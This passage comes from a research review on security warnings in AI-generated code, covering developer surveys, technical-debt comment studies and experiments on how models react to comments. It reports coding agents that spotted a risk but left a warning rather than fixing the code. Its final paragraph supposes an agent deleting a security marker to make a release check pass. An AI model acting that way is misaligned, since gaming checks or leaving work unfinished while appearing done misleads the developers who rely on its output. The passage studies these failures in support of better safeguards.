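Yet the paper also suggests "inline flagging" of risky code patterns, which is a form of specific warning. The two recommendations are compatible if the flag is part of a security check built into the workflow. The paper lists flagging alongside automatic security reviews of new code and a step where the developer states security requirements before the assistant writes anything sensitive. In the MD5 example, the assistant would first ask how to protect the passwords. It would then check its own code and flag the MD5 line only if the developer needed it to match old hashes. Nobody has tested this combination. The paper's evidence that warnings can help comes from the experiment by Serafini and colleagues.

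If developers now think about security mainly when they review code, a comment beside the flaw is at least there when they need it. A generic notice would only remind them to do a review they already plan to do.

### Which kinds of warning developers prefer

Danilova and colleagues interviewed 14 professional developers and 12 students, and held a focus group with seven academic researchers. They used printed pictures of eight types of warning, and added the last one during the study after feedback from participants at a security start-up:

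- a yellow underline with a marker beside the line
- the same in blue, with a lock icon
- a list of all the problems in the code
- a list of security problems only
- a message in the output of the compiler, the program that turns source code into a form the computer can run
- a pop-up while the developer is coding
- a pop-up when the developer commits code that has security problems
- the same pop-up with a button that creates a ticket, so that a colleague can deal with the problem

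The study did not cover code comments, suggested fixes, or the wording and accuracy of warnings, so it doesn't show whether developers prefer generic notices or specific warnings.

They then surveyed 50 people, nearly all professional developers. To keep the survey short, they merged similar types into six and calculated a preference score from 0 to 24 for each.

| Type of warning | Mean preference score |
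|---|---|
| Marker beside the line | 16.9 |
| List of problems | 16.6 |
| Compiler message | 14.7 |
| Pop-up on committing | 14.7 |
| Pop-up on committing, with a ticket | 14.5 |
| Pop-up while coding | 12.8 |

Pop-ups while coding scored significantly lower than markers and lists, and no other difference was significant. Even so, 11 of the 50 respondents preferred these pop-ups to markers. Respondents also disagreed about when they wanted warnings. They could choose more than one answer, and 64% chose before committing, 56% before running the program, 42% right away while coding, and none chose "never".

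Danilova and colleagues attribute this variety to the purpose of the code, the developer's knowledge and habits, the team and the company. Several interviewees wanted to be able to turn warnings off in a test project but not in software about to be released. At companies that stressed security, developers fixed problems as they arose or before handing in their work, because company policy required it. Some public-sector developers had general security guidelines, but nobody checked whether they followed them.

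A code comment is most like the marker, since it appears next to the flaw and doesn't interrupt anyone. It probably has the same weaknesses. Some interviewees said they tended to ignore yellow markers, and one found markers hard to locate in a large project. But a comment is in the shared file, so everybody gets the same one, whereas a marker exists only in one developer's editor, which can recolour or hide it. If security comments had a standard format, as Morkonda and colleagues proposed, each editor could display the same comment as a marker, a list entry or a check before committing, depending on what its user prefers.

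Developers disagreed about the ticket button. Those at security-focused companies liked it, but one from the public sector warned that "Reporting frees me of responsibility!" A TODO comment makes it just as easy to leave a flaw for somebody else, but 60% of survey respondents said their organisation had no person or team responsible for code security.

### How many false alarms developers say they would accept

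Christakis and Bird surveyed 375 developers at Microsoft about static analysis tools in *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (2016). 90% of the developers would tolerate a tool if 5% of its warnings were false alarms, 47% would tolerate it if 15% were, and 24% would tolerate it if 20% were.

An AI assistant could easily exceed these limits. In the earlier example with 100 snippets, 6 of the assistant's 22 warnings (27%) were false alarms. At least three quarters of the Microsoft developers would have found that rate too high. If developers read a generic notice on every snippet as a warning of a flaw, it would be wrong 60% of the time.

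The same symbols as before give the accuracy an assistant would need. Let *p* be the share of code that is vulnerable, *d* the share of vulnerable code that gets a warning, and *t* the largest share of wrong warnings that developers accept. The assistant can then warn about at most this share of sound code:

*f* = *tpd* / ((1 − *t*)(1 − *p*))

| Code that is vulnerable | Detection rate | Highest *f* if 15% of warnings may be wrong | Highest *f* if 5% may be wrong |
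|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 70% | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| 12% | 40% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 12% | 70% | 1.7% | 0.5% |

To keep false alarms to 15% of its warnings, an assistant could wrongly flag only one or two of every hundred sound snippets in everyday code, where about 12% of files have a detectable weakness. About half of the developers would still find 15% too many.

The limits are a rough guide, because they come from what developers at one company said about older tools in 2016. The same developers split almost evenly when they had to choose between fewer false alarms and fewer missed problems. A small majority (55%) would rather accept false alarms that are easy to recognise than false alarms in critical code. A comment could make a false alarm easy to recognise by stating its assumption, for example "unsafe if this text is a password". A developer who uses MD5 to check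 whether a file has changed could dismiss that warning in seconds.

Developers told Christakis and Bird that their largest complaint was unwanted checks being switched on by default, followed by badly written messages and then false alarms. A notice that an assistant adds to everything would invite the same complaint about unwanted defaults. Among developers who used comments to switch warnings off, 56% liked them. Among those who used annotations, which are labels outside the comments, 76% did.

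### How developers say they check AI-generated code

For *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024 and analysed 190 Reddit posts and comments. Interviewees commonly said they read AI-generated code, ran it and fixed what didn't work, and then put it through their team's usual tests and reviews.

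Most of the interviewees checked whether the code worked. Only some checked specifically for security, and one said they didn't check it at all. They distrusted the security of the assistants' code largely because they had seen the assistants make ordinary mistakes. Those mistakes are little help in spotting code like the MD5 function, which works but is insecure. That function is only three lines long, but another interviewee, who generated only a few lines at a time, saw no risk in doing so: "Those are small functions; they don't have security concerns at all."

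Some interviewees complained that assistants sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong, and wanted them to indicate uncertainty. That is close to asking for a specific warning, though it would help only if assistants indicated more uncertainty when they were more likely to be wrong.

A mid-2024 survey found some demand for written caveats about AI code. In *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI*, Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya (2025) surveyed 105 people who write software, about half of them students, hobbyists and others who didn't describe themselves as professional developers. Among all respondents, 49% found it more important to document the purpose and limitations of AI code than of their own, and 19% disagreed. Security comments can document such limitations, but the survey didn't ask whether people write or read them. For security reviews, 44% said they spent more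 time on AI code than on their own.

Coding agents have since made review harder, because they produce large changes across many files. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 coding agent users in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). About half (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, but 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with it, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half said they sometimes approved code without fully understanding it, because rewriting it would take too long.

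A specific warning would save these reviewers effort by showing them where to look, if it was usually right. Many would accept an interruption, since 65% wanted the agent to stop and check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers who generally dislike pop-ups may still want one for the few changes that could do serious damage.

### Reasons and behaviour

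Developers' own accounts are most useful for explaining why they skip checks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% said agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. One respondent wrote that the AI created more work than it saved, adding, "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it." Respondents who felt more pressure to keep up with others were more likely to say they approved code they didn't fully understand, although the correlation was weak (0.21).

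Team rules also matter. Only 9% of the developers Christakis and Bird surveyed had stopped using static analysis. Of these, 24% stopped because their team no longer required it, and another 18% because they had moved to a team or company that didn't use it. Requiring someone to resolve every security comment before release might therefore do more than wording the comments better.

What developers say about their own behaviour is less reliable. Yardim and colleagues found that developers copied AI-generated code despite saying they distrusted it. Klemmer and colleagues noticed that their interviewees described careful checking, while people with AI assistants wrote insecure code in experiments, and concluded that professionals overestimate how well they can check AI code for security. Preferences can mislead too. Participants who rate a picture of a warning have had no chance to get used to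 it, so their ratings can't measure habituation.

Some survey respondents may not be developers. A recruitment company supplied Danilova and colleagues with 129 people for their survey, and 96 of them couldn't work out what a short program prints. The researchers excluded those 96, but a survey without such a test would have included their answers.

People who know about a risk don't necessarily report more caution. Wu and colleagues surveyed people about how often they approved an agent's actions, such as running a command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These answers concern agents' actions rather than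 code. They also don't show that knowing about risks makes people careless, because people who give agents more freedom may run into more problems.

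## Evidence from code repositories and deployed software

A project's version history is a more reliable record of what developers did than their own accounts. Researchers can use it to see when a comment was added to a file, when it was removed and what else changed at the same time. The closest evidence on security notices comes from research on self-admitted technical debt, such as the TODO comments developers leave in their code.

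### What happens to debt comments

In *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*, Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues tracked comments admitting technical debt through the histories of five open-source projects. Developers removed most of the comments, usually ones they had written themselves. The average removal rate was 74.4%, according to a summary in *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021), which also cites a larger study by Bavota and Russo in which developers removed about 57%.

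Half of the removed comments were gone within 18 to 172 days, depending on the project. The average time to removal was much longer, from 82 to 613 days, because some comments stayed for years. Both figures exclude comments still present at the end of the study, so they understate how long debt comments last.

A comment can disappear without anyone fixing the problem it describes. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, revisited the same five Java projects to see what had happened to the code. After they cleaned the data, 2,243 of 3,727 comments (60%) appeared to have been removed. The share ranged from 31% in Hadoop to 85% in Log4j. They then excluded comments about whole classes or files and comments that developers had only moved or reworded, which left 1,691 removals.

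| What happened to the code when the comment disappeared | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole class or method disappeared too | 736 | 44% |
| The method stayed the same | 176 | 10% |
| The method changed | 779 | 46% |

Zampetti and colleagues describe the first group as largely accidental removals, because developers seldom deleted the code to address the comment. Deleting vulnerable code removes the vulnerability unless the replacement repeats the mistake, but the fix can't be credited to the comment.

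An unchanged method also does not always mean the problem remained. In one case from the Tomcat project, an earlier change had probably already solved it. In another, the developer decided the requested feature would make the code "messy" and removed the comment.

The 46% is therefore closer to an upper limit on repairs than an estimate of them. In 339 of those 779 cases, the developer had changed more than half of the method, so the original problem may have disappeared in a general rewrite. *Wait For It* (2019) found that 58% of the commits that removed a debt comment didn't fix the problem it described.

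The figures from Zampetti and colleagues allow a rough estimate for all debt comments, if comments about whole classes behave like the rest. Out of 100 comments, about 60 seem to disappear. Excluding comments that were only moved or reworded leaves about 51, and only about 24 disappear along with a change to the method.

Only about 8% of these removals had a commit message that acknowledged them, directly or indirectly. In a survey by Maldonado and colleagues, developers said they mostly removed debt comments while fixing bugs or adding features, but Zampetti and colleagues could link only 46 of 997 commits to a bug fix. The true number of bug-fixing commits is probably higher, because commit messages don't always mention the bug.

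These comments covered all kinds of shortcomings, and Zampetti and colleagues don't report security separately. Developers had also written them about problems they already knew of. When an AI assistant writes the comment, perhaps nobody remembers the problem and intends to come back to it. The developers who wrote the comments did most of the removing in these projects, so comments from an assistant could last longer.

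### Debt comments about security

Code comments that point to security problems seem to be rare. Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues (2024), in *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?*, searched 8,812 records of technical debt for security terms and checked the matches by hand. They found 201 records that pointed to a security problem, including 29 of the 4,071 code comments (0.7%) and 123 of the 3,276 passages from issue trackers, where developers report and discuss problems (3.8%). An issue can have an owner and a status, which makes it easier to follow up than a comment.

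Some of the 29 comments were specific enough to act on, such as "TODO: Validate port as numeric". But 69 of the 201 records were too vague to match to a CWE entry. In one, a developer wrote that "the original logic looks not safe" and asked for a better way. This comment, like the review TODOs that OpenSSF suggests, is more specific than a generic notice but less specific than a warning about a particular flaw.

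The same paper includes a survey of 222 people who had worked on open-source software. Nearly 90% had at some point used a comment, commit message, issue or pull request to point out a security problem. Many did so to help colleagues find and fix weak code, and some did so to remind themselves, including one who wrote that "if I do not write something I will forget it in some months".

Half of the respondents tended to agree that such pointers could create risks. When asked which risks, 131 said attackers could use the pointers to find vulnerabilities. Another 38 worried that wrong or unclear pointers could give developers a false sense of security or send them after flaws that don't exist.

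Security comments can add information to a scanner's report. In *Reading Between the Code Lines* (Díaz Ferreyra, Mock and colleagues, 2026), researchers collected 135 debt comments about security problems in C and C++ functions and ran three static analysis tools on the code. The tools flagged 114 of the 135 cases, but the CWE types they reported overlapped by only 6.42% with those the researchers had assigned to the comments. The missed cases often involved problems that depend on how the program runs, such as race conditions, in which two parts of a program use the same resource at once without coordination.

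The low overlap doesn't show which source was right. The researchers ran the tools with their default settings, and assigning a CWE type to a short comment takes judgement. Two researchers with security experience independently sorted 361 candidates, and their agreement was only fair even on whether a comment was about security (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An assistant that put the CWE number in a standard place would spare later readers these judgements, provided the number was correct.

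### Debt comments that mention AI

Some developers write their own caveats about AI-generated code. In *TODO*, Al Mujahid and Imran (2026) collected 6,540 different comments that mentioned AI tools from public Python and JavaScript projects between November 2022 and July 2025. Of these, 81 also admitted a shortcoming.

In 34 of the 81 comments, the developer was unsure about the AI's code and left the checking for later. One developer kept a function Copilot had suggested and wrote, "I have no clue what the regex is doing". Programs often use a regex, a pattern for matching text, to decide which input to accept, so a mistake in one can be a vulnerability. In another 22 comments, the developer blamed the AI for a problem, such as code that didn't work.

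Postponed testing accounted for 17 of the 81 comments (21%), compared with about 2% in an older collection of technical debt comments. The sample is small and the older collection came from different projects, but the difference is consistent with interviews in which developers described leaving more of the thinking until after the code was written.

A comment such as "TODO: test this Copilot generated code" works much like a generic notice, except that a developer chose to write it. Al Mujahid and Imran didn't track whether anyone later tested the code and had no separate category for security.

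Their figures also can't be used to estimate how common notices are. They counted identical comments only once, so a standard notice at the top of 10,000 files would have counted as one comment. The figures also leave out developers who had doubts but didn't write them down, or didn't name the AI tool.

### Warnings beside copied code

Before AI assistants, developers often got ready-made code from Stack Overflow, where other users could post a warning below it. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million free Android apps for security-related code that also appeared on the site. They found such code in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet.

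One insecure snippet turned up in 180,388 apps, while all the others together turned up in 43,941. It makes an app accept any certificate, so an attacker who intercepts the connection can pose as the server. The researchers couldn't prove that the developers had copied it from Stack Overflow, because the developers and the people who posted it there could both have taken it from a third source.

Stack Overflow users had posted warnings about this snippet. More generally, insecure snippets with warnings appeared in more apps than insecure snippets without them. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing warned and unwarned code in deployed software. At first sight, the result suggests that warnings are useless or even harmful.

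Popularity is a more likely explanation. Insecure answers with a warning averaged 16,534 views and a score of 15.5 from users' votes, compared with 10,001 views and a score of 6.2 for those without one. When more people see a piece of code, more of them copy it, and somebody is also more likely to notice the flaw and post a warning. The comparison used total copies, so it can't separate copies made before the warning appeared from those made afterwards.

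These warnings also appeared on the web page, outside the code, so the result applies more to notices in a chat window than to code comments.

Developers could have copied a comment into the app's source code along with the snippet, but this study couldn't have detected it because the researchers examined compiled apps, which don't contain comments. To study notices in deployed software, researchers need both the source code and evidence that the program is in use.

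### Warnings in vibe-coded applications

Deng and colleagues studied vibe-coded applications, which people build largely by telling an AI agent what they want. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and chose 200 at random from the web applications that were online. AI agents audited the code for flaws, and two researchers then checked whether an attacker could exploit each one.

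Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability, and the total was 1,186. About two thirds of the vulnerabilities were of critical or high severity. In one application for a healthcare provider, missing access checks exposed a large amount of customer information.

The 91% figure is compatible with the much lower share of individual files with a detectable weakness, because the audited applications had about six vulnerabilities each and the median application in the full collection had 100 files. A generic notice on a whole application would nearly always be right, but the application's owner would still have to search about 100 files.

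Some of the code contained accurate warnings that nobody had acted on. Deng and colleagues classed 50 of the vulnerabilities (4.2%) as "forgotten obligations", meaning that somebody had marked the code as temporary or unfinished, for example with a TODO, and it went online anyway. One was the login function that never checked passwords. Of these, 90% were critical or high severity, compared with 66% of all the vulnerabilities.

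The 50 cases show that code can be released with a vulnerability even when a comment marks the unfinished security work, but not how often this happens. The audit would not have counted cases where a developer or agent saw a TODO and finished the work before release. Calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many security tasks were originally marked with comments.

Deng and colleagues also tested when agents repeat such mistakes. They took 70 of the vulnerabilities, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent to build the same feature again. They did this three times under each of eight conditions, which varied the model, the prompt and the agent's instructions. The flaw came back in 434 of 1,680 runs.

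In 90 of those 434 runs (21%), the agent recognised the risk but still produced insecure code. Often it wrote a warning, comment or recommendation instead of fixing the code. The experiment stopped when the agent finished, so it doesn't show whether a user would have read the warning and asked for a fix. But people who build applications this way often have little security expertise, and Deng and colleagues recommend preventing the agent from finishing a task while a risk is unresolved.

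The flaw came back in 25.7% of runs when the agent was given a short, plain prompt, compared with 11.0% when the prompt also asked for production-ready code and 11.9% when it included a set of security instructions. The security instructions didn't help with forgotten obligations, which came back in 6 of 21 runs with or without them. That is too few runs to be sure, but searching for unfinished security tasks before release would be a simple extra check.

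### Why warned code can look worse

Deng and colleagues didn't compare applications with and without notices, and Zampetti and colleagues followed only code that already had a comment, so neither study can show whether the comments made the software safer.

Comparing marked and unmarked code wouldn't settle the question either, because if an assistant's specific warnings are accurate, they appear on code that was riskier from the start. Developers' own comments seem to follow the same pattern. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues cite a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, in which more than 55% of comments about technical debt were associated with insecure code.

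Developers can also remove evidence of a warning when they act on it. A careful developer who replaces MD5 with Argon2 will probably delete the warning comment, because it is no longer true. The repaired function then looks like code that never had a warning, and the comments that remain are mostly ones that nobody acted on.

The earlier example with 100 snippets shows how large these distortions can be. Scaled up to 1,000 functions, 400 are vulnerable, and the assistant warns about 160 of those and 60 of the 600 sound ones. Suppose that developers then fix half of the vulnerable functions with a warning and none of the others. The warnings have prevented 80 vulnerabilities, but a researcher who looks only at the final code could get very different results:

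| What developers do with the comments | Vulnerable, among functions with a warning | Vulnerable, among functions without one |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them all in place | 80 of 220 (36%) | 240 of 780 (31%) |
| Delete them after a fix | 80 of 140 (57%) | 240 of 860 (28%) |
| Delete them after a fix or a false alarm | 80 of 80 (100%) | 240 of 920 (26%) |

The number of vulnerable functions falls from 400 to 320 in every row, yet the code with warnings looks worse each time. The warnings look completely ineffective in the last row, where developers handle the comments most sensibly.

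Other habits bias the result in the opposite direction, making warnings look more effective than they are. If developers delete warnings but keep the flaws, some vulnerable code is counted in the group without warnings, which makes that group look worse. Teams that ask their assistant for security comments may also review code more carefully than other teams, so their software could be safer for reasons unrelated to the comments.

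Researchers could use version histories to follow code from the commit that introduced each security warning, even if the warning comment was later deleted. They could then count the repaired functions whose comments are gone. But they still wouldn't know how many of those functions developers would have repaired without a warning.

Researchers could test whether warnings keep flaws out of deployed software by having an assistant check all its code but show only a random half of the resulting warnings. They would then compare how many of the flagged flaws reached deployed software in each half. Random selection would make the two groups equally risky at the start, and deleted comments wouldn't matter because the assistant would have its own record of every flaw it had flagged. However, the company running the test would knowingly withhold warnings about code it believed to be vulnerable,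 so it would need a way to catch the serious flaws before release.

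## Tests of how AI models respond to security comments

A coding agent reads a project's existing files before changing them, so the next reader of a security comment may be a model. The model receives the comments along with the code and writes its answer in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one based on what is likely to follow the text so far. A comment can therefore change the new code even if nobody asked the model to act on it.

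The tool determines which comments reach the model. *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models* (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2021) lists notices at the top of a file, imports, and existing code and comments among the parts that can go into the input. A short file fits in whole, but a tool has to choose extracts from a long one, so a notice on line 1 may not reach a model working on line 2,000. Some completion tools also send the code below the cursor, so a comment can influence code that the model writes above it.

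### TODO comments as input

A TODO comment can work as an instruction to fix something or as a sign that the nearby code is unfinished. *Are Prompt Engineering and TODO Comments Friends or Foes?* (OBrien, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) tested both possibilities with 380 TODO comments from public Python projects. For each comment, GitHub Copilot wrote the function three times from slightly different input, and the researchers judged whether the code still had the shortcoming the comment described.

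| Input | Functions without the shortcoming |
|---|---|
| Function name and description | 82 of 380 (22%) |
| The same, plus the TODO comment | 66 of 380 (17%) |
| The same, plus the comment without the word "TODO" | 99 of 380 (26%) |

Adding the TODO comment brought the shortcoming back in 29 of the 82 cases where Copilot had avoided it. With "TODO: Document" in the input, for example, Copilot left out explanatory comments it had written when the TODO was absent. OBrien and colleagues think this happens because the model imitates public code, where code next to a TODO usually lacks what the TODO asks for. Without the word "TODO", the same text looks like a description of finished code. Comments that asked for a concrete action also worked better than vague complaints.

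The comments covered all kinds of shortcomings, and the test used an early version of Copilot. Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Solution or Skeleton?*, found a much stronger effect in newer open models that were completing a file. They placed one other function above the one the model had to write. If that function was finished, the typical model left its own unfinished on 3% of tasks. If it contained only "TODO: implement" and a statement that does nothing, the figure was 98%. Describing the functions as not yet implemented in a line at the top of the file, rather than as fully implemented, raised the share of unfinished answers by a median of 22 percentage points.

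The effect was smaller in real GitHub files, where an unfinished function earlier in the file raised the share of functions that models wrongly left unfinished from 0.5% to 7.1%. The effect disappeared when models answered freely in a chat. Coding agents also work from instructions, so they may be less likely to copy a TODO. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only three instruction-trained models in a chat and no agents.

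### Flawed code inside a comment

Developers often disable old code by turning it into a comment. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found commented-out code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python projects. CodeQL found defects in about a fifth of the commented-out lines they could check.

To test how commented-out defective code affects AI assistants, researchers took 1,000 Python files with a defect that CodeQL had flagged and cut out the defective code. They put it back as a comment, at positions from eight lines above the gap to three lines below it, and asked GitHub Copilot and Cursor to fill the gap. Each assistant ran with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how many of the 1,000 answers contained the original defect. The last two columns are averages over the 11 comment positions.

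| Assistant and model | No comment added | Flawed code in a comment | Flawed code in a comment, tagged "Vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 483 (+23%) | 453 (+15%) |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 502 (+21%) | 498 (+20%) |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 533 (+25%) | 562 (+32%) |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 717 (+22%) | 688 (+17%) |

The largest increase was 58%, from 416 to 658 defects, when Copilot used Claude and the comment was three lines below the gap. Copilot was much more sensitive to comments below the gap than above it, but Cursor didn't show this pattern. The flaw itself mattered, because commented-out code without a defect led to fewer defects than flawed code did. Defects still rose when the researchers deleted the second half of each commented-out passage, so the assistants weren't simply copying.

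Only 207 of the 1,000 defects were security vulnerabilities, and many of the others just made code harder to maintain. Huang and colleagues report lower defect rates for vulnerabilities than for other types of defect, so the average increase may not apply to security. The models tested date from 2024.

The "Vulnerable" tags before and after the flawed code are the closest thing in this experiment to a security notice. Across the four combinations, they reduced the added defects by only about 8%, and with GPT-4o in Cursor the number of defects rose. Like the "HIGHLY insecure" comment that Morkonda and colleagues found, the tags did not specify a weakness or include a fix.

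An explicit instruction worked better. When the researchers added "Do not refer to the commented-out code" to the prompt, with the comment one line below the gap, total defects fell by 5% to 22%. They consider this insufficient, but the totals include hundreds of defects that the assistants produced even without the comment. Of the defects the comment added, the instruction removed 23% to 55% in three combinations and all of them with GPT-4o in Cursor.

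### Security hints before a model writes code

A comment that describes a weakness gives the model different information from a comment that contains flawed code. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) gave eight models such descriptions as hints in the prompt. Each task targeted one weakness, and CodeQL checked the answers for it.

In one test, the model first listed five weaknesses that the task might lead to, then wrote the code with its own list in view. In another, the hint named the correct weakness and explained how it could arise in that task. The researchers also had models repair code after CodeQL had found a flaw. The model received either CodeQL's short message or a longer explanation by GPT-4o with suggestions for a fix. These are the results for SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python tasks, as the percentage of programs that contained the target weakness:

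| Model | No hint | Own list of five | Correct weakness explained | Repair after CodeQL's message | Repair after explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0 | 22.3 | 19.0 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 9.9 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.0 | 15.7 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 23.1 | 20.7 | 16.5 | 19.0 | 17.4 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 24.0 | 24.0 | 17.6 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
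| DeepSeekV2-16B | 27.3 | 25.6 | 18.8 | 25.6 | 25.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 12.4 | 22.3 | 9.1 | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 9.9 |

GPT-4o's own list of weaknesses roughly halved its rate of insecure code, while GPT-3.5's list nearly doubled its rate. Much of the difference came from how accurate the lists were. On the 70 tasks where GPT-3.5's list missed the target weakness, the rate rose from 4.3% to 22.9%. On the 61 tasks where GPT-4o named the weakness and described it correctly, the rate fell from 27.9% to 6.6%. A false alarm in a comment could therefore make a model's code worse as well as waste a developer's time. This pattern did not hold on the study's other two sets of tasks, where lists that missed the target weakness were associated with slightly lower rates on average.

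Small errors in a comment may do less harm than naming the wrong weakness. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023) found that comments helped the old Codex models with simple bugs even when the comments showed a slight misunderstanding of the code.

Yan and colleagues also tested hints that gave only the weakness's CWE number and official name. On SecurityEval, these lowered the target rate by an average of 5.3 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for hints with an explanation. The number and name seem to provide most of the benefit for a model, although few developers in the study by Mamede and colleagues chose the CWE number as helpful.

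Neither type of hint helped much on CyberSecEval, a set of longer tasks based on real projects. The target rate fell by less than two points on average, and the share of programs with any weakness hardly changed. These tasks tended to produce several weaknesses at once, but the hint named only one. A specific warning has the same limit if a model treats it as a complete list of weaknesses. The researchers didn't test whether the programs worked, so some of the gains on any of the three sets could have come from changes that broke the code.

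A small experiment with GPT-5.2 suggests that security information in the input still helps newer models write more secure code. Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *A Quasi-Experimental Developer Study of Security Training in LLM-Assisted Web Application Development*, trained 12 developers to put security requirements in their prompts. Confirmed weaknesses fell from 162 before the training to 111 after, and critical ones from 24 to 5. Every developer did the untrained round first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The study also tested prompts rather than comments.

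### Warnings as repair instructions

A warning about a flaw already in the code can prompt a model to repair it. In the repair columns of the SecurityEval table, even CodeQL's short message lowered the target rate for every model. GPT-4o improved the most, and the share of its programs with any weakness fell from 41.3% to 13.2%.

In an example from Yan and colleagues, a program unpacked an archive into a folder, and an attacker could use `../` in a file name to write files outside that folder. After CodeQL's message, the model cleaned up the file names but still let `../` through. After the explanation, it checked that each file would end up inside the folder before unpacking it.

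On CyberSecEval, CodeQL's short message reduced the target rate by an average of 5.5 points, compared with 4.2 for the explanations, which averaged about 300 words and often covered several weaknesses. The researchers suspect that weaker models followed only part of the longer instructions, though the explanations may also have been less accurate. A comment about a single flaw, placed beside it, avoids some of this difficulty.

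*On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which Copilot Chat fixed up to 55.5% of weaknesses after receiving a scanner's warning messages. In the paper's own tests, which included GPT-5, some changes meant to make code safer introduced new weaknesses, often in code that the model had added to check user input. A team should therefore scan the code again after an agent has acted on a warning.

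These warnings were all part of a conversation, but Pearce and colleagues put theirs in code comments, which ranged from a brief note about a bug fix to a detailed comment that included the flawed code. Together, the models repaired every artificial example at least once but struggled with real historical bugs. Those models are now very old, but the experiment shows that a comment alone can prompt a repair when the tool removes the flawed lines and asks the model for a replacement.

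### Describing the fix or preserving the flaw

These results suggest a distinction between a comment that describes a flaw and its fix and a comment that keeps flawed code in view. The specific warning in the registration example describes the fix, because it gives the Argon2 call to use. A comment that preserves the flaw might be:

```python
# Insecure, do not use:
# digest = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
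```

A model that continues the file after the Argon2 comment has a secure call to imitate, but after the other comment its only example is the MD5 call. The "Vulnerable" tags did little to stop assistants from reproducing such flaws. Deleting old insecure code is safer than labelling it, and the project's history still keeps a copy.

None of these experiments compared the two kinds of comment on the same flaw, and the models had different tasks. Yan and colleagues asked models to avoid or repair a weakness, while Huang and colleagues asked assistants to fill a gap. In the repair tests, the models could see the flawed code and still fixed some of it, so the request to fix the flaw may matter more than whether the model can see the flawed code.

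In the registration function, though, the specific warning is above MD5 code that still runs, so the model's input includes both the fix and the flaw. That should help an agent asked to repair the function, but an agent asked to add a password reset might either follow the comment or copy the MD5 line. Copying is a risk because the current agents tested by Sun and colleagues wrote far fewer secure solutions when similar code in the project was insecure. A team could add a rule to an instruction file like OpenSSF's requiring agents to resolve a security comment, or ask about it, before they reuse the code below it.

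### Generic notices and markers that software can read

None of these experiments gave a coding agent a generic notice. The "Vulnerable" tag had fixed wording, but it appeared only on flawed code, and the assistants were completing single files. A generic notice gives a model even less information than the tag because it doesn't mark the flawed lines. It could also do harm if a model took "may contain security flaws" as a description of the code it should write. This is a guess based on how the models tested by Zhang and colleagues responded to a header about unfinished functions, and the effect may not occur in agents.

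If ordinary software can read a comment, no model has to interpret it. *Where Is Self-admitted Code Generated by Large Language Models on GitHub?* (2024) lists several general reminder tools for TODO comments, including a framework for writing them in an executable format, a library called todo_or_die and a GitHub bot. It is unclear whether any build system in use blocks a release over an unresolved security marker.

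Such a check would be easy to build. If every specific warning began with a fixed marker such as `SECURITY-OPEN`, a team could run this before each release:

```bash
if grep -rn "SECURITY-OPEN" src/; then
  exit 1
fi
```

The command searches the source folder, prints each line that contains the marker and stops the release if it finds any. It doesn't need a model and works even if nobody has opened the file. A distinctive marker might also avoid the associations a model has with the word "TODO", though this is untested.

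Deleting the comment satisfies the check just as well as fixing the flaw, and an agent told to get a failing build to pass might delete it. The team would therefore need a second check that compares each new version with the last and sends every removed marker to a named reviewer for approval. Neither check can find a flaw that nobody marked.
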